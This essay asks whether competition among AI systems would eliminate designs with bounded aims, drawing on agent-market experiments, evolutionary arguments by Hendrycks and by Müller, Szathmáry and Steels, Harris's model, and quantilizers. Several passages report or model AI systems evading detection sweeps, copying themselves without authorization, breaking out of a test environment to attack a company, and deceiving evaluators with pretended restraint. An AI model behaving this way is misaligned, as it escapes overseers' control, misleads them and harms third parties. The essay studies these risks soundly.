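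The agents in the experiment probably weren't reasoning this way, since they changed their behavior immediately. The added instructions also didn't tell them to stop once they reached the target, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent that stopped would compare with one that continued.

### Fast sellers and strong negotiators

Speed matters among AI agents too, if buying agents take the first offer they get. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants and building contractors. The buying agents were told to find a business that met all of a customer's needs at the lowest price, but they accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely accepted the third.

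Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for "response speed over quality". The advantage was smaller in at least one case. When GPT-4.1 chose contractors, it accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5. More importantly, they describe no test in which a later offer was better than the first. If all three offers are equally good, a buyer loses nothing by accepting the first, and its choice shows only how it breaks a tie.

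Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence that hasty buying leaves customers worse off. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit (the value of what they bought minus the price) fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o and by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list makes early offers more likely to come from unsuitable businesses, and that agents accept them anyway, but they have not tested this explanation separately.

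If it is right, a seller in such a market would gain more from answering sooner than from cutting its price, much as a trading firm gains from a faster connection. The buyers were told to get the best result for the customer but behaved as if any acceptable offer would do, which Bansal and colleagues call "satisficing". An agent's instructions therefore don't reliably predict whether it will settle for a good-enough result, and an experiment on bounded aims would have to check what the agents actually do. The market in this experiment did not remove buyers that made poor deals.

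A more capable model can also win better terms. For Anthropic's *Project Deal*, volunteers told Claude what to buy and sell, at what prices, and how to negotiate. Their agents then haggled on Slack, and the volunteers exchanged the actual goods. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes four versions of the market that ran at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each volunteer had a 50 percent chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The Opus agents got better deals than the Haiku agents.

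Volunteers were assigned models at random, so the advantage of those who used Opus can't have come from better goods or more sensible prices. But stronger and weaker models differ in size, training data and the computing used to train them, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

The volunteers chose whether to ask for a hard-driving or an easygoing negotiator, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of style. Somebody who asked for a tough negotiator may also have set a higher price or had something better to sell. The researchers would have had to assign style at random, as they did with the model.

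### An agent that stops

None of these studies varies whether an agent's aim is bounded while holding its model, speed and budget constant. El and Zou compared trained and untrained versions of one model, and both tried to win as many contests as possible. The agents of Ying and colleagues also tried to win every contract, both before and after they rewrote their instructions. The MemeEconomy tournament changed the model along with everything else.

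The arithmetic market would be the easiest to adapt, because its agents already share a model and a starting balance. Researchers could tell every agent its balance and give half of them a rule to stop answering once they had earned 700 units. Where errors cost money, an agent that was right 94 percent of the time would reach this limit after about ten rounds. It would then neither earn nor lose money, so it could never go bankrupt.

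An agent that stopped answering would survive but would no longer be copied. By the 25th round its average profit would have fallen to 28 units a round, while an identical agent that kept answering would still be making about 70. New agents inherit their prompts from the five most profitable survivors, so nearly all of them would get the prompt without the stopping rule. If every agent also had to pay 20 units a round to stay in the market, an agent that stopped with 1,700 units would go bankrupt after another 85 rounds. Here, the charge for staying and the rule for copying could matter as much as the agents' aims.

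## Does any of this show that competition would eliminate AI systems with bounded aims?

In the arithmetic market with a stopping rule, an agent that quit at 700 units could survive indefinitely but leave almost no copies of its prompt. People who expect competition to eliminate bounded aims think something similar would happen to AI systems in general, and their argument has four premises.

1. AI systems differ in whether their aims are bounded, and a copy keeps the aim of its original.
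2. Systems with unbounded aims gain more money, users or computing power than systems with bounded ones.
3. The designs that gain more also multiply more, because their owners copy them or because they copy themselves.
4. Nothing offsets the advantage, whether a law, a customer's preference or an owner's decision.

If all four hold for long enough, bounded systems' share of the total shrinks toward zero, though their number may still grow. Suppose bounded and unbounded systems start equally common, and bounded ones multiply by 5 percent a year and unbounded ones by 10 percent. After a century, bounded systems are less than 1 percent of the total, but there are about 130 times as many as at the start. They would disappear only if the two kinds competed for something scarce, such as a fixed supply of computing power.

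### Hendrycks's case

The best-known argument of this kind is in Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the second condition even when developers train a new model from scratch, because developers reuse successful designs, data and training environments.

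He expects competition to change what owners allow as well as which systems survive. After a year of getting good advertisements by writing detailed instructions, a company may stop writing the instructions and just ask for a new campaign. Later it may give the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Each step saves money, so companies that refuse it lose ground to those that take it.

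Hendrycks also argues that agents with weak constraints generally outperform agents with strong ones because they have more options. An agent with instructions not to get caught breaking the law can take a profitable illegal action that is closed to an agent with instructions never to break it. If *A* is the set of all available actions, *L* the legal ones and *U* the profit from an action, then

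$$\max_{a \in A} U(a) \ \ge\ \max_{a \in L} U(a)$$

because every action in *L* is also in *A*. The two sides are equal whenever the most profitable action is legal. The inequality also assumes that the agent correctly identifies its best action. In the MemeEconomy tournament, agents that used their freedom to post harmful memes mostly earned less than they would have without it.

A constraint of this kind limits how a system may pursue its aim, while a bounded aim limits how much it pursues. A program built to make exactly $10,000 might break the law to do so, and another might seek unlimited profit legally. Hendrycks's argument is therefore a direct reason to expect weaker constraints but only an indirect reason to expect unbounded aims. It extends to unbounded aims only if the owner has a use for the money that a bounded program leaves behind and can't get it some other way.

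One of his own examples shows how long other advantages can protect a weaker design. Microsoft kept people using its browser, Internet Explorer, partly by making it necessary for certain websites and preventing users from removing it. For years this access mattered more than quality, but the browser eventually declined as it became incompatible with more and more of the web, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022.

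### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more qualified version of the evolutionary argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people lose control of it. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels write that selfish copying then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

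One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In a world like that, it takes little more than arithmetic to show that bounded aims lose. Suppose one program copies itself until there are a thousand copies and then stops for good, while another never stops. The second fills the rest of the memory. If new copies overwrite old ones, it eventually replaces the first program's thousand copies too. A limit on copying is a handicap by definition there, because success consists only of copying.

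In the breeder scenario people can select for whatever they like, but the three researchers doubt that people would stay in charge. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives their reasons. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not help the animals escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which makes a system better at deceiving and evading people. Imperfect control also favors systems that escape it, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

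The second effect can be fast. Suppose a million unauthorized copies of a program are running and one in a thousand is hard to find. Each sweep removes 99 percent of the ordinary copies and half of the hard-to-find ones. The hard-to-find copies make up about 5 percent of those left after one sweep and 71 percent after two. The researchers conclude that people must keep complete, centralized control over AI reproduction.

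### The reply from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich had already answered Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. An animal population is usually considered domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and feral once they lose that control. By this criterion, AI systems have so far been domesticated, because developers decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision would be very dangerous.

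Boudry and Friederich deny that a competitive market amounts to the same thing. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it, and an accident or attack could ruin a company. The security failures that the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that regulators would find it harder to list what could go wrong with AI, because it has a much wider range of uses than aircraft, and that engineers understand AI less well than aircraft.

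Müller and his coauthors objected that anyone can copy and modify a published model, so many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes this objection and replies that medieval farmers also bred crops without any central plan. He thinks that having many breeders with different wishes would make it less likely that one type of AI takes over everywhere. He also points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

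In *Reply to Boudry*, a response to a letter in PNAS, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that testers of a complex system can observe only its behavior and may miss rare catastrophic failures. This is a serious difficulty, because a system that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. They also cite experiments in which models copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Because the possible harm is so great, they want regulators to act before the evidence is complete.

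In his response in *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that testers will see only outward behavior, but says the same was true of animal breeders for thousands of years. He objects that precaution can also do harm, as with the deaths from air pollution that followed opposition to nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

A reader commenting on that essay cites an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The attack is good evidence that developers can lose control of what their systems do. It would support the evolutionary argument only if it also affected which systems multiply, for instance if the agents that broke out left more descendants than those that didn't. The commenter gives no evidence of that.

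This exchange is mostly about whether AI systems will become selfish, and it leaves bounded aims less protected than Boudry's position might suggest. A breeder who rewards only profit will discard a program that stops early as surely as blind selection would. The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly rewrites coding agents and tests the new versions on programming problems. Müller and his coauthors see it as a step toward the ecosystem scenario, while Boudry considers it still domesticated because people chose the tests. In either case, an agent that stopped after solving 60 percent of the problems would score lower than an otherwise identical agent that kept going, and would probably have fewer successors.

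Breeders can also keep a trait that open competition would remove. Short-stemmed wheat does badly among taller plants, which shade it, but farmers plant whole fields of it because it yields more grain and is less likely to fall over. Many buyers of AI systems also want limits, such as an agent that buys only the ten chairs they asked for. Competition for such customers would favor agents that stop when the job is done, and the companies selling them could still seek as much profit as possible.

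### A model in which people set the rewards

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, separates what people control from what they don't. In his model, each AI program designs its successors, and

$$y(t+1) = QF\,y(t)$$

Here *y*(*t*) lists how common each design is in generation *t*. *F* holds each design's fitness, which is the computing power people give to its descendants. *Q* holds the probability that one design will produce another as its successor. People choose *F*, but *Q* depends on how the programs work.

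Fitness need not rise under this equation. If every program designs exactly one successor and each successor is worse than the last, fitness can fall toward zero. A design's long-run success depends on its whole line of descendants. Harris measures this by averaging fitness within each generation and then taking the geometric mean of those averages over time. Suppose one design's descendants alternate between a fitness of 3 and 0.2, while another's always have a fitness of 1. The first line has the higher ordinary average, 1.6, but it shrinks by 40 percent every two generations, while the second stays the same size.

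Harris proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has a fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself. This is the best formal support for the elimination argument, since whatever people reward most will then take over. By the same reasoning, people could make bounded designs win by giving them the most computing power. The model leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs can't adjust their designs in response to people or to one another.

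People can reward restraint only if they can recognize it. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution will favor both ability and deception. Suppose evaluators add a program's score for usefulness to its score for apparent restraint. A program with a truly bounded aim scores 5 and 2, for a total of 7, while one that only pretends to have one scores 6 and 2, for a total of 8, so the evaluators' choices would spread pretended restraint. Boudry thinks such deception would not last, because companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving.

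Harris suggests letting programs reproduce according to objective performance, such as on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for fooling an evaluator. But if the objective measure were earnings, it would also remove the reward for real restraint, leaving programs with bounded aims worse off than under human judges who can be fooled. The proposal would help these programs only if the task tested whether a program stops, for example by leaving it money and a profitable opportunity after it had reached its target.

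### What bounded designs give up

A program that stops at a profit target gives up everything it could have earned afterwards. Other limited designs lose less, and how much they lose depends on the kind of contest.

Suppose that offers arrive one at a time, with values spread evenly between $0 and $100. A satisficer that accepts the first offer above $90 looks at ten offers on average and gets an average of $95. A program that takes the best of 100 offers gets about $99. But if each look costs five cents, the satisficer nets $94.50 and the other program about $94. A program that took the search cost into account would accept the first offer above about $96.80 and would also net about $96.80 on average, more than either. The best searcher thus behaves like a satisficer with a well-chosen threshold, so accepting a good enough offer doesn't show that a program has a bounded aim.

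Satisficing doesn't guarantee safety, because a satisficer may accept any option above its level, including one that reaches it in a disastrous way. In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what experienced human traders would do, ranks the actions by expected value, and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. If *q* is 10 percent, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. A mistake that the human traders would make one time in a million would occur at most one time in 100,000. A maximizer would make the same mistake every time if that action had the highest expected value.

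The guarantee weakens over a series of choices. If harm depends on a particular combination of five actions, a quantilizer with a *q* of 10 percent could be up to 100,000 times as likely to produce that combination as the traders are. A program that sends thousands of orders a day could therefore lose most of the protection, unless each order's harm is separate.

Quantilizers limit how hard a system optimizes, even when the objective has no stopping point. They would be bounded in the sense used here only if the objective were bounded too.

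Suppose a firm has 100 candidate quoting rules, again with values spread evenly between $0 and $100. A maximizer picks the best rule, worth $99 on average. A quantilizer picks at random from the best ten and gets about $94.50 on average. It does as much calculating as the maximizer and gives up less than 5 percent of the value.

### Where the trading analogy breaks

The trading evidence is mainly about speed, and a program can be fast whatever its aim. Nobody recorded the aims of the fast firms' programs in Stockholm, and some could have had a daily profit target. A developer can likewise run a bounded AI system on the same chips as an unbounded one and train it on the same data.

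A moderate system can even outperform a maximizer if it considers more options. In the example with 100 quoting rules, a quantilizer that considered 1,000 rules and picked at random from the best ten would choose a better rule than the maximizer in about 61 percent of cases. This reduces safety, because picking from the best 1 percent can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution.

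Successful traders also accept strict limits, such as caps on their positions. This is evidence that competition doesn't remove every restriction, but it doesn't show that bounded aims survive, because a limit on a program's positions doesn't bound the program's aim.

In ad auctions, people choose the autobidders' targets. If autobidders with modest targets disappeared, it would be because advertisers had stopped wanting them or had gone out of business.

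### Where it holds

The argument that competition would eliminate AI systems with bounded aims is stronger in markets where the advantage comes from more thorough search. When simulated traders were equally fast, a program that kept trying new rules overtook most of its rivals. In first-price auctions, a bidder that chooses each bid separately can win slots that a bidder using the same multiplier for every bid can't. A design that stops searching early would lose some of these gains even if it had the same hardware and data as its rivals.

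A small loss matters more if success depends only on rank. The quantilizer that chooses from the best ten of its 100 rules gives up less than 5 percent of the value. But if it competes against a maximizer with its own 100 rules, and the better rule takes the whole prize, the quantilizer wins only about one contest in ten. Firms racing for a stale quote face a contest like this, and so may companies competing for a customer who always buys the top-ranked model. If the prize is divided in proportion to quality, the quantilizer gets about 49 percent of it.

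Reinvestment can turn a modest shortfall into a large one, as it does for traders who take more money out of the market than their rivals. The same could happen to an AI company that spends this year's revenue on training next year's model. A bounded system that brought in 5 percent less than its rivals would leave less money for training its successor, which might then fall further behind. The gap would keep growing only as long as extra spending improved the model and the company couldn't raise the money elsewhere.

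Some limits also slow a system down. A profit target has little effect on speed, but a system that needs a person's approval for each trade will lose every race decided by microseconds. A quantilizer that scores 100 candidates before each order is slower than a fixed rule, but no slower than a maximizer that scores the same 100.

### When harsher competition favors worse learners

*Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) finds that stronger competition can favor worse algorithms. It models two firms that compete for users while learning what users like. Each firm faces a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a program repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it doesn't know. To find the best option, the program sometimes has to try one that looks worse, which researchers call exploration.

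Both firms announce their learning algorithms at the start and can't change them. Users arrive one at a time, knowing the algorithms but not what earlier users received. A firm learns only from the users who choose it.

Suppose a familiar page layout is worth 60 cents to each user. A new layout is worth either 90 cents or 10 cents, with equal probability, and one visit is enough to find out which. A greedy firm always shows whichever layout currently looks best, so it keeps the familiar one. An exploring firm shows its first user the new layout, which is worth 50 cents on average, and then keeps the better of the two. Every later user gets 75 cents on average.

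If all users pick the firm that offers them more, the first user goes to the greedy firm, which offers 60 cents instead of 50. The exploring firm learns nothing, so every later user faces the same choice and the better algorithm never gets a visitor. Mansour and colleagues prove that, with users like these, each firm's best strategy is never to explore on purpose, whatever its rival does.

Milder competition reverses the result. If one user in ten picks a firm at random, the exploring firm gets at least 5 percent of users. By the eleventh user, there is about a 40 percent chance that it has already tried the new layout, and its average offer rises just above 60 cents. From then on, every user who compares the two firms chooses it. Mansour and colleagues show that a firm with a sufficiently better algorithm generally wins this way, though a rival can sometimes beat it by mixing that algorithm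 with the greedy one.

If users' choices shift only gradually with quality, the better algorithm wins under weaker conditions, but each firm typically keeps about half the users. If all users choose at random, a firm gains nothing by improving. The incentive to adopt a better algorithm therefore follows an inverted U and is strongest when competition is moderate. Economists had found similar curves, but usually because better technology costs money, whereas here the better algorithm loses even if it is free.

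This result gives mixed support to the elimination argument. Very harsh competition can make a program lose because it searches more thoroughly, so it doesn't necessarily produce the hardest optimizers. But the greedy algorithm that wins has no stopping point, and the rule that defeats the more thorough program would also defeat any firm that offers today's user slightly less. A system would lose all its customers at once if its restraint made it slightly less useful to them, but none if its restraint reduced only its owner's profit.

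### What each side would have to show

To show that competition would eliminate bounded aims, researchers would first need to find or build a market where bounded systems compete with otherwise identical unbounded ones. If the bounded systems earned less, researchers would have to check whether owners could recover the difference by running more of the bounded systems or giving them new targets. They would then have to show that owners, or the systems themselves, spread designs in proportion to earnings. A few such markets would not settle the matter for AI in general, since the arithmetic experiment suggests that a change in fees can reverse what succeeds.

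Müller and his coauthors need further evidence, because their strongest scenario requires people to lose control of reproduction. That evidence would be variants that copy themselves without permission, pass on their differences and, because of those differences, outnumber other variants over several generations. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. Regulators could start by counting unauthorized copies and how many generations of them appear before anyone removes them.

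Defenders of bounded designs need to show only that somebody would keep them even if they earn less than unbounded ones, because the loss is small, customers prefer systems that stop, or the law requires a limit. Boudry and Friederich's airline comparison would be more convincing if buyers could judge an AI system's aims the way passengers can judge an airline's safety record. At present, a buyer who sees an agent stop at its budget can't tell whether it would have continued with a larger one. One direct test would be to offer competing agents a profitable deal after they have reached their targets, publish which ones decline it, and see whether customers move toward or away from those agents.
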